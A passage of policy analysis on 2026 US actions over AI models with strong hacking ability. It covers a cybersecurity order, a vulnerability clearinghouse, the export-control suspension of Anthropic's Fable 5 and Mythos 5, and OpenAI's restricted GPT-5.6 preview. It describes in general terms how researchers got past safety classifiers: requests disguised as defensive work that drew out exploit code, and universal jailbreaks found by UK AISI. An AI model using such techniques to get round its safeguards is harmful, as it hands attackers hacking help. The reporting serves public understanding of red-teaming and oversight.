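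The NSA also has an interest of its own, because a model that is good at breaking into computers could help it gather foreign intelligence. Three days after signing the June order, Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which told the national security agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff. An agency that wants early access to such models has a reason to set the threshold low, so that more of them qualify. The June order mentions requirements on how the government may use a developer's model, and the framework could bar the NSA from using a model in its own operations during the review, but the order does not require such a ban.

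The NSA's expertise is a strong reason for it to take part, but not a reason to give it the whole decision. In the 2024 test of OpenAI's o1, the NSA and CISA lent experts, while the civilian institute ran the test and published the results. Officials could have kept that division of work and added a classified annex comparing the model with known attackers. Concentrating the decision in the NSA is easier to justify if speed matters more than letting other developers learn from the decision, since a developer could get an answer from one official within the 30 days.

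When Trump signed the order, Nick Leiserson of the Institute for Security and Technology told Cybersecurity Dive that neither AI nor cybersecurity was among the Treasury's "core competencies", and he blamed earlier cuts for CISA's smaller role. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, welcomed the "course correction" but said it could not undo years of damage to the country's cyber defences. Software trade associations praised the voluntary approach. King & Spalding noted that the White House denied in a social media post that it was overseeing AI models, saying such "government overreach" would chill free speech and innovation.

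### Defending federal networks

Section 2 mainly covers the government's own defences. The Defense Department and the committee responsible for national security systems had 30 days to prioritise protecting their networks. CISA had the same time to issue directives for civilian agencies and to help those agencies, state and local governments, and operators such as rural hospitals and community banks get better security tools.

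Those tools were to include covered frontier models "where appropriate". CISA's deadline was 2 July, but the other agencies had until 1 August to decide which models were covered. CISA therefore could not have known in its first month which models this part of its task referred to.

On 10 June, eight days after the order, CISA (2026) issued its main directive, Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which civilian federal agencies must follow. CISA told reporters that the directive reflected priorities in the order, but it had already discussed the new deadlines with some agencies, and eight days would have been very little time to write the directive from scratch. Trump's order probably gave more weight to work already under way.

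Agencies now decide how urgently to repair a flaw by asking whether the affected system is exposed to the internet, whether an attacker could automate the whole attack, whether a successful attack would give control of the system, and whether anyone is already exploiting the flaw. If the answer to all four questions is yes, the agency has three days to fix the flaw and must check whether someone has already broken in. Agencies can take longer to fix less dangerous flaws.

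Organisations were falling behind on repairs under the old approach. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* cites a Verizon report showing that organisations fully repaired only 26% of the flaws on CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The median repair took 43 days. CISA analysed one large agency and found that only 1% of its flaws needed a repair within three days, while 60% could wait until the next system upgrade.

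Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's list, expected three-day deadlines to be common and doubted that more than a hundred agencies could meet them. Agencies have 180 days, until 7 December 2026, to comply, so it is too early to know whether he was right.

Section 2 also set two smaller tasks. OMB had 30 days to look for existing grants that could support AI tools for finding vulnerabilities, and the Office of Personnel Management had 60 days to expand cybersecurity hiring through the US Tech Force. That programme began in December 2025 and had taken on only ten people by the time Trump signed the order, according to Washington Technology.

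### The Gold Eagle clearinghouse

The Treasury also had 30 days to set up a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. The White House announced it under the name Gold Eagle on 14 July, twelve days after the deadline. According to the announcement, the programme was already receiving reports of flaws and deciding which to handle first (White House, 2026).

It is meant to solve a problem created by the same abilities that worried officials about Mythos Preview. AI models can now find flaws faster than people can check and repair them. Several organisations may find the same flaw and report it separately, and a volunteer who maintains free software may receive more reports than anyone could read. Attackers can also use the same models. The security firm Mandiant said in March that attackers had working exploits an average of seven days before patches arrived.

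Gold Eagle receives reports of software flaws through VINCE, a platform run by the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University. The platform uses AI and other automation to analyse and rank them. The most important go to the institute's CERT Coordination Center, whose analysts can work with the software's maker on a fix before details become public. Government agencies can then tell hospitals, banks and power companies which patches to install first. Gold Eagle will also search for flaws itself, using Mythos and other closed models, an unnamed White House official told reporters, according to CyberScoop's *White House details 'Gold Eagle' clearinghouse for AI cyber threats* (2026).

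All of this depends on companies choosing to take part. The White House announcement did not list the participants or explain how the programme would select software for testing. Mayer Brown's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) noted that it was also unclear how long participants would keep a flaw secret and whether software makers would commit to fixing it. A long period of secrecy gives the maker time to write a patch but leaves users exposed to a flaw they don't know about.

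Companies may have good reasons not to join the programme. In Pape (2026), *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub*, a cybersecurity lawyer warned that a bank reporting a flaw in its own systems creates a record that regulators or people suing it might later use. In GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring 'Machine Speed' to Cyber Defense*, Shane Barney, a former federal security chief, expected getting companies to take part to be one of the programme's biggest challenges.

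Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, said the coordination centre did not have enough money for the analysts it would need, so reports could wait for weeks or months. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Treasury had not specifically asked for money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget request. Moussouris also said a single database of unrepaired flaws would be very attractive to hackers. She still thought the programme could be valuable if it checked reports, removed duplicates and sent fixes to everyone affected.

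Other specialists were less convinced that the government needed a new body. In Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026), Alex Stamos, a security chief, said that private companies were already doing this work well and that Congress had given the public role to CISA. Dan Lorenc of Chainguard thought that worries about false reports were out of date, since companies had become better at separating real flaws from AI-generated mistakes. But he also saw an important role for the government in telling people about flaws and how to respond to them. Stamos and Lorenc both work for companies that sell software security, and Chainguard runs its own project for coordinating vulnerabilities.

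That is probably where Gold Eagle can help most. The government knows which industries foreign hackers are targeting, and a small software maker usually does not. To show that this knowledge helps, the Treasury would need to publish figures such as repair times from before and after the programme began. Moussouris urged it to record a baseline in August, before it was too late to measure any improvement.

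### Prosecutions

Section 4 directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into or damage computers, or to commit other crimes during a break-in. It cites existing federal laws on identity fraud, computer crime and wire fraud, and creates no new offences, which only Congress can create. It sets no deadline or target number of cases.

Section 4 specifically covers using AI agents to obtain data unlawfully for a criminal purpose. Levi and colleagues advised companies to check that neither their own staff nor outsiders could use their AI systems this way. An agent that enters someone else's server by mistake during a test is a harder case, because prosecutors generally have to prove that a person acted knowingly or intended the crime. The section gives no guidance on who would be responsible if the developer, the tester and the user had all told the agent to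 stay out.

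## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, ten days after Trump signed the June order, the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The department relied on export-control law, not the order, which authorises no mandatory licence for AI models. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, and the public regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

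### The release and the testing before it

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June as the same underlying model with different safeguards. In Fable 5, which anyone could use, separate AI systems called classifiers look for risky requests, including those about hacking, and pass them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic lifted the hacking safeguards in Mythos 5 and gave that version only to partners in Project Glasswing. A Fable 5 user who got past the classifiers might therefore reach some of the hacking ability that had worried officials since April.

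A jailbreak is a technique for getting past such safeguards. Many jailbreaks unlock one narrow behaviour, while a universal jailbreak unlocks a wide range. At launch, Anthropic reported that outside researchers in a bug bounty, a programme that rewards people for finding flaws, had spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak without finding one. It also disclosed that UK AISI had made progress towards one in a brief first round of testing.

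In the weeks before the launch, the US government, UK AISI, private firms and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable 5's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic did not say which US agency took part, how many hours that agency spent or what it found. CAISI is the most likely candidate because it had an agreement to test Anthropic's models before release. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* concluded that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results in Anthropic's own report on the models.

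The two sides disagree about whether officials approved the release. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) quotes a source close to Anthropic as saying that the company told the government the planned date several times and that the government did not object. Two days later, Anthropic went further and said it had received explicit approval, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). Officials told Axios that the company had failed to "honor" the June order. But the order was a week old when Fable 5 came out, and agencies had until August to write the procedure. Officials had no agreed way to clear a model, so one office's approval might not have bound another.

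### The shutdown on 12 June

Trust between Anthropic and the government was already weak. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes a dispute over who could use Mythos. Officials had approved Anthropic's list of 111 organisations, many of them overseas, but the company later told them it had added about 50 more. According to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite, one was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company had quickly cut off a global telecommunications company when the government asked. Other reports named SK Telecom, which denied any link to China. The White House had threatened export controls over the affair, and the NSA was pressing for them before Fable 5 came out.

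The immediate cause was a report from Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak in Fable 5 and told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on a call he had scheduled to discuss something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so that day, stressing that the hacking abilities of all frontier models worried him. At least five other companies also contacted senior officials that evening or the next morning, Axios reported. The White House asked the NSA to check Amazon's findings, and the agency agreed that users could get around the safeguards, according to eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington*.

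On Friday 12 June officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1 p.m., according to a source at the company, officials called and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down both models, citing a "national security threat" without giving details. Anthropic did not comply. At 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model, inside or outside the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

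By about 10 p.m. Anthropic had taken both models offline worldwide. The letter did not cover American users, but the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Its other models stayed available.

### The negotiations and the terms of return

Anthropic's technical staff arrived in Washington that weekend. People from CAISI and the Office of the National Cyber Director took part in the talks, and Lutnick joined by phone from the G7 summit in France, according to WIRED's *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026). The talks ended on Tuesday 16 June with the controls still in place.

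Officials gave different accounts of what would end the suspension. David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, wrote on X that the administration wanted to lift the restriction once Anthropic fixed the jailbreak (Tom's Hardware, *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*). An official quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, which might take a few weeks. Anthropic could do little about those systems, though it could patch a safeguard. Herrera and Nolan cite press accounts of a third demand, for safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible with current models.

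Access returned in two stages. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first, but only for users the government had approved. On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for the model. More than 100 American companies and federal agencies could then use it, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

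On 30 June, Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models, eighteen days after imposing it. Fable 5 came back the next day, which is why some accounts count nineteen days. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) lists three commitments by Anthropic recorded in Lutnick's letter: to detect and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for present and future releases, and to report malicious activity. Commerce reserved the right to reinstate the requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. The letter contains no criteria for doing so and no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal.

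According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, staff to work with government testers, and computing power for the testers' research. When it finds a serious jailbreak, it will tell officials and let them test the fix. It will also take part in the vulnerability clearinghouse that the June order created.

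Many of these promises extend work Anthropic was already doing, so it is hard to tell how much the government gained apart from the patch. Anthropic says CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Strong safeguards can still have a gap, but if Anthropic's account is right, the Commerce Department's own testers thought highly of safeguards that the department had just treated as grounds for a worldwide ban.

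### Export-control law and AI models

The Commerce Department did not publish the directive, but an official confirmed to reporters that it had sent one, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) noted. Bloomberg published a copy on 16 June. The provisions Lutnick cited are therefore public, but his reasons for thinking they covered the two models can only be inferred.

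The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control exports of civilian goods, software and technology that also have military uses. Its Bureau of Industry and Security does this through the Export Administration Regulations, which include public lists of controlled items. To act faster or more quietly, the bureau can notify a company by "is informed" letter that it now needs a licence for particular transactions. The requirement takes effect at once, without the public comment that normally precedes a new rule.

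The department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Those letters typically concern specific customers, and broader public restrictions often follow. The letter to Anthropic covered every foreign national in the world and applied to a product that was already on sale, which customers used over the internet without receiving a copy. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called it unprecedented to treat an AI model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology.

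Lutnick cited two provisions. One lets the bureau require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepted that this concern had some factual basis, given what the models can do. But the concern does not explain why an engineer in Canada needed a licence. The other provision allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office, four members of Congress from both parties asked Lutnick whether he had followed the interagency and public notice process that the same section of the law requires.

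A harder problem is what exactly Anthropic was exporting. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. (Lawful permanent residents do not count as foreign.) Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considered three things that the government might treat as the technology:

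| Possible export | Argument for controlling it | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model | Ordinary users never receive them, so the control would mainly affect foreign employees |
| Dangerous answers | Information needed to develop or use controlled hacking tools may itself be controlled technology | The directive covered the whole models and did not identify particular answers |
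| Any use of the model | It matches what the directive restricted | The department has traditionally treated remote use of software as outside export controls |

The department based that traditional view on three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which were still on its website when it wrote to Anthropic. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to let the department control remote access. Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein read the bill as a sign that legislators thought the department did not yet have this power.

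The department could reply that access to a model sometimes leads to the loss of the technology, because a rival can send the model huge numbers of questions and train a competing model on the answers, a practice called distillation. Anthropic has accused foreign laboratories of doing this. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the regulations exclude object code, the form of a program that computers run, from the deemed-export rule, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. By the same reasoning, a chatbot's answers are probably not a controlled release either, despite the risk of distillation. The regulations also exempt widely available software, which might have helped Anthropic in court.

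Rozenshtein found the legal framework at least plausible on its face, although he wrote on 15 June, before Bloomberg published the letter. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Fortune that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". The department would have had a fairly good case for controlling the weights, but a much weaker one for controlling all foreign use, as the directive did.

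Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. Lutnick withdrew the requirement a week later, which left little for a judge to undo, and no court had ruled on the question by the time access returned.

Another objection is that export controls suit physical goods and not software. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that they work only where officials can use physical chokepoints to track and stop a product. The argument holds for a downloadable model, but a model that runs only on a developer's approved servers does have a chokepoint, as Anthropic showed when it withdrew Fable 5 worldwide in under five hours. Anthropic lacked a way to sort its users by nationality. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* describes the legal mismatch more precisely,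 saying that people abroad gain access to the model's abilities while the technology stays in the United States.

### The dispute over the evidence

Both sides agreed that Amazon's researchers had got past a safeguard. The researchers used requests that resembled routine defensive work to get Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Security teams often use such demonstrations to understand what they need to repair.

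Anthropic argued that the result was harmless because other models could do the same. It reported that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and that every model it tested, even the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the demonstration. In Anthropic's view, Amazon had reached only the "safety margin", the probably harmless requests that Anthropic blocks in case some are dangerous.

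Sacks described the jailbreak as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon". IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* summarises a Politico account that officials were "unmoved" by the arguments of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, because they thought Amazon's findings were proof enough. But the NSA reportedly concluded only that users could bypass the safeguards, which does not establish that the bypass gave an attacker anything new.

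The outside evidence mostly supports Anthropic, with some reservations. Katie Moussouris of Luta Security read Amazon's report and found that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders ask. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents. But Anthropic had given her the report, and she was the only outside expert known to have seen it. More than 80 security executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated, but most of them were probably relying on other people's descriptions of it. Anthropic ran the comparison with other models itself and did not publish how many attempts each model had.

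A government laboratory could have tested the competing claims fairly simply by giving the same hacking tasks, from easy to very hard, to Opus 4.8, the jailbroken Fable 5 and Mythos 5. If the jailbroken Fable 5 did no better than Opus 4.8, the jailbreak would have added little. If it approached Mythos 5 on the hard tasks, officials would have had good reason to keep it offline. Amazon's demonstration alone could not rule out the second result, because it showed what the researchers had achieved in a few days, not the most the jailbreak could achieve. UK AISI's progress towards a universal jailbreak was another reason not to assume that the safeguards would hold.

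Anthropic has since proposed a common scale for rating jailbreaks in such disputes, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. A jailbreak would score higher if it took an attacker well beyond existing tools, worked for many kinds of attack, needed little effort to use and was easy to obtain. Amazon's finding would score low on the first criterion if Anthropic's comparison is right, but perhaps higher on ease of use. The scale would help both sides describe a jailbreak in the same way, but as first proposed it set no score at which a developer should withdraw a model.

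The jailbreak of Fable 5 also doesn't explain why the directive suspended Mythos 5, whose hacking safeguards had been lifted on purpose. The dispute over Anthropic's foreign partners is a more likely reason, and it would explain why the first exemptions went to American organisations.

### The case for acting at once

Officials had to decide before anyone knew how much the jailbreak could unlock. If it unlocked even part of Mythos 5's ability, attackers could use each extra day to find flaws in other people's systems. Anthropic could switch a suspended model back on, but nobody could take back an exploit once a criminal had it. One official told Politico that export controls were "a last resort" after hours of pleading with the company.

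The lawyer Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, argues similarly that export controls have always covered intangible technology, and that they exist to govern products like frontier models, which have both civilian and military uses. Even some of the administration's critics accept part of this. The blogger thezvi, in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, denied that there had been any real jailbreak, but thought Anthropic should have taken Fable 5 down when asked. In thezvi's view, the White House needs the power to take such a model offline and deserves some deference when it declares an emergency, but someone has to examine the claims afterwards.

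This is a good argument for a suspension of a few days, but a much weaker one for eighteen, because government experts were meeting Anthropic's engineers by the fourth day and could have tested the claims. The delay also hindered security work, since for two weeks Project Glasswing's partners could not use Mythos 5 to look for flaws. Danny Jenkins of the security company ThreatLocker told Fortune that criminals "don't care" whether they are allowed to export something.

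### Notice, reasons and equal treatment

Anthropic had 90 minutes to respond to the demand that it withdraw the models. Its statement that evening described the government's evidence as purely verbal. Administration officials blamed the company for not taking the problem seriously. The two sides also disagreed about whether Amodei had been reachable. According to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, an official said the company had told officials he was at a wellness retreat, while a source close to Anthropic denied this and said its executives were in touch within 15 minutes. A written emergency procedure, with named contacts and a deadline for replying to specific findings, would have prevented that argument.

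The members of Congress sent Lutnick twelve questions on 18 June. They asked for the evidence behind the directive and the criteria for ending it. They also asked who in the administration would decide and whether the department had tested other companies' models against the same standard.

An official had partly answered the last of these questions, telling Axios that other models did not pose the same kind of threat because they did not surpass the bar that Mythos had set. CAISI's later benchmark results for GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview only partly support that distinction. The government had not published the bar, so OpenAI could not have calculated how close its next model was to it.

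Anthropic's earlier dispute with the Pentagon made it easier to suspect unequal treatment. The Defense Department wanted a contract allowing it to use Anthropic's models for "any lawful purpose". The company insisted on exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. When they failed to agree, the administration told all federal agencies to stop using the models and in February labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label it had never before applied to an American business. Anthropic challenged the label in court. After the June directive, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "every passing day" proved the Pentagon was right to throw the company out.

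A White House official told Axios that the two disputes were completely unrelated. The evidence for retaliation is circumstantial, and some facts count against it. Officials had worked with Anthropic on Glasswing after the Pentagon dispute began, and Trump said after the negotiations that Amodei had "responded very responsibly" (TechSpot, *Anthropic's Fable 5 shutdown ends with tougher safeguards and federal approval*). The government also asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Still, a charge of favouritism is very hard to disprove when officials act in private and give no reasons.

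### A voluntary scheme beside a compulsory power

Anthropic had done much of what the June order invites developers to do. It had told officials about the release in advance and let the government test the safeguards, but this did not prevent the suspension three days after launch. The testing produced information but no decision that bound other officials. The formal framework might not have helped either, because the order has the NSA's director decide which models are covered, while the Commerce Secretary controls export licences. A developer could therefore satisfy the director and still receive a letter from the Secretary.

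One person familiar with the directive called it a "de-facto licensing regime" and predicted that companies would not defy the White House again. The official who described the Mythos bar said any model at or above it would need to go through the administration. Both accounts are hard to reconcile with a voluntary scheme, because refusing to take part now looks dangerous for companies.

The suspension may also make people less willing to report flaws. Amazon reported a flaw to the developer and then to the government, as a careful company should, and within about a day the government moved to take the product away. A researcher who finds a minor flaw might now keep it from officials, and a developer might give outside testers less access. A clear rule for how serious a jailbreak must be before the government acts would reduce that risk.

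Export law is also a poor substitute for a power to recall dangerous models, because it covers only foreign nationals. The directive worked as a worldwide recall only because Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreign nationals. If it could have, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5. If developers start verifying nationality so that they can keep serving Americans, the next such directive will leave the model available to most of its existing users, at least in the United States.

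Foreign customers have more reason to worry. In July 2025, Trump created a programme to sell packages of American AI systems to allies. Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) pointed out that suspending a model for those same customers conflicts with the programme. A Canadian hospital that builds its software on an American model can now lose access in an evening, with no warning and no one in Washington to appeal to.

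## The limited preview of GPT-5.6

On 26 June 2026, while Claude Fable 5 was still offline, OpenAI released its new GPT-5.6 models to about 20 organisations. The company had not originally planned to limit the release, according to a Politico report cited in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Readies GPT-5.6 Launch as White House Lifts Restriction Request*. Two White House offices had asked for the limit. The offices had no written procedure to follow, because agencies had until August to finish the June order's framework.

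### The request and the release

GPT-5.6 comes in three versions: Sol, the most capable, followed by Terra and Luna. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI had been showing the models to officials for about a month before the launch, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, met White House officials in early June. The company thought it might have to stagger the release, but it did not expect the government to approve each customer or to limit the launch to about 20 customers.

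The request came from the National Cyber Director's office and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, it was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. A source told Axios that officials made the request because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability and they wanted to be sure its safeguards were adequate.

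Altman discussed the model with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on Wednesday 24 June. According to Axios' source, Lutnick wanted to be sure all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved it. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic’s Mythos* describes the call more bluntly as a warning not to release the model without approval. OpenAI presented its cooperation as voluntary, and no law required it. But twelve days earlier, Lutnick had imposed the licence requirement that took Anthropic's models offline, so Altman had good reason to take even a polite request seriously.

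The next day Altman told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" during the preview, according to the Miami Herald's *White House orders early access to new OpenAI models*. In a memo first reported by The Information, he wrote that this was "not our preferred long term model" and that he hoped for a general release a couple of weeks later.

OpenAI expected to admit more companies in the second week of the preview, but Stan (2026) still put the number at about 20 on 8 July in *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout*. According to Nextgov's *OpenAI’s advanced GPT-5.6 models to be publicly released* (2026), OpenAI announced on the evening of 7 July that it was expanding the preview globally and would launch all three models that Thursday. OpenAI did not say how many companies were included in this last stage, which lasted less than two days. The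 general release followed on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began and almost exactly when Altman had hoped.

Some outsiders had used GPT-5.6 before the limited preview. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) quotes one software executive who had been testing it "for months" and another who complained of losing access. OpenAI may therefore have cut off some early testers to comply with the request.

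### Who chose the partners

OpenAI's public wording played down the government's role. The company announced that it was starting with trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", which could mean merely that officials received a list. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI launches most capable GPT model after delayed rollout* (2026), based on Reuters reporting, used similar language. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave Fortune slightly more detail, saying it shared names and the government gave feedback.

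Most news reports went further, as Altman had when speaking to staff. WCCB Charlotte's *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* describes roughly 20 customers approved by the administration, and Tom's Hardware wrote that the government had "handpicked" them. In July, however, a White House official told Axios that decisions about the timing and scope of a release "rest entirely with the companies".

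Most likely, OpenAI proposed customers and officials could object to any of them. The word "handpicked" suggests that officials drew up the list, which doesn't fit OpenAI's description of the process. The White House official was right about the law, but Altman's remark to staff suggests OpenAI treated an objection as a veto.

This arrangement resembles the joint selection of trusted partners in the June order. But the criteria were still unwritten, and OpenAI did not name the organisations it admitted. A security company left out could not tell whether officials had rejected it or OpenAI had never proposed it. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat and co-author of a bipartisan AI bill, objected that the administration was deciding "company by company" who got access, with "No law. No process. No oversight." Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called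 the wider pattern an "informal" licensing regime.

### OpenAI's assessment of the model's hacking ability

OpenAI rates its models under its Preparedness Framework, an internal policy on severe risks. Its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) rates all three models "High" for cybersecurity, one level below "Critical". A model counts as High if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale hacking, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It counts as Critical if it can develop working exploits for unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a goal.

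Sol easily passed the High threshold. It scored 96.7% on OpenAI's set of 63 difficult capture-the-flag challenges, so close to the maximum that the set can hardly measure further improvement.

To check for Critical ability, OpenAI had Sol search widely used, well-defended software for flaws, in campaigns that could last several days. Sol found bugs and some of the building blocks of an exploit in Firefox and in Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, but it did not produce a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI attributed this mainly to Sol's poor judgement about which leads to pursue and how to turn a crash into control of the program.

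This is reasonable evidence that Sol was below Critical, but OpenAI acknowledged that longer runs or a different harness might reveal more capability. The definition also depends on what a model can do without people. In August, OpenAI researchers used GPT-5.6-Cyber, a security model built on Sol, to find two previously unknown flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. An attacker could have combined them to escape the browser's sandbox, the barrier between a web page and the rest of the computer, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026). Google fixed the problem.

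That discovery does not contradict the June rating, because people were directing the work and the model was a specialised version. But criminals can also work with a model. To find out how much Sol would help a skilled hacker, officials need a test in which skilled hackers use it, which the Critical definition does not require.

Outside testers disagreed about how much better Sol was than GPT-5.5, which was already public. Irregular, an AI security company, rated the two as equal or Sol as slightly stronger. Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges that involved finding and exploiting unknown flaws in current products, but none of the nine hardest. UK AISI found a bigger difference. Sol completed the institute's 32-step attack on a simulated company network in 7 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in 2 of 10. If the two models were equally good, a gap at least that large would still appear by chance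 about one time in fourteen.

Claude Mythos Preview had three successes in April, compared with Sol's seven. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches Claude Mythos rival GPT-5.6 Sol*, OpenAI said Sol roughly matched Mythos Preview on ExploitBench with about a third as many output tokens. The article also reports that Mythos 5 led with around 80%. "Mythos-like" was therefore a fair description if officials meant Mythos Preview. But without a published threshold, outsiders couldn't tell which result, if any, had prompted the request.

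### The safeguards and the jailbreaks

OpenAI trained the models to refuse prohibited hacking requests. In Sol and Terra, classifiers also monitor the model's internal activity for signs that it is about to produce something harmful. If they detect any, the system pauses the answer while a second check determines whether to block it. OpenAI also scans conversations with all three models, reviews suspicious accounts and reserves its most sensitive hacking assistance for vetted security professionals.

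OpenAI ran automated attacks for more than 700,000 GPU hours to look for universal jailbreaks. The most effective jailbreak it found initially let the model complete 10% of a set of hacking tasks. After OpenAI made changes, the model completed none of the tasks under the same attack.

UK AISI had much more success, finding universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published with the general release. The testers often took only hours to find one, and some jailbreaks allowed long tasks such as developing an exploit. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each one, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones. A criminal would probably need longer, because the testers could read the monitoring model's reasoning, as they could with GPT-5, and could also see immediately what the classifiers had flagged.

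These findings are hard to reconcile with the government's treatment of Fable 5. UK AISI had only made progress towards a universal jailbreak before that model's launch, and the Commerce Department suspended the model after Amazon found what Anthropic considered a narrow jailbreak. If getting past the safeguards was reason enough to suspend a model, GPT-5.6 should not have gone on general release on 9 July. A more sensible rule would be based on how much a jailbreak helps an attacker and how quickly the developer can block it. The release of GPT-5.6 is defensible under that rule, but the length of Fable 5's suspension is much harder to justify.

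### What ended the restriction

A source told Axios that the administration gave OpenAI a "green light" after more testing and meetings. CAISI did the testing, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. The source cited no test result. The White House official rejected the idea of a green light, saying "No such permission is required or granted" and that any testing was voluntary.

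OpenAI's own account makes the government's role sound more like approval. Smillie (2026) reports in *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S* that the company said it had received a green light from the government's leadership. Altman told CNBC on release day that OpenAI had made "many changes" during talks with officials including Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. He did not specify the changes, and Nextgov noted that it was unclear whether OpenAI had altered the models themselves.

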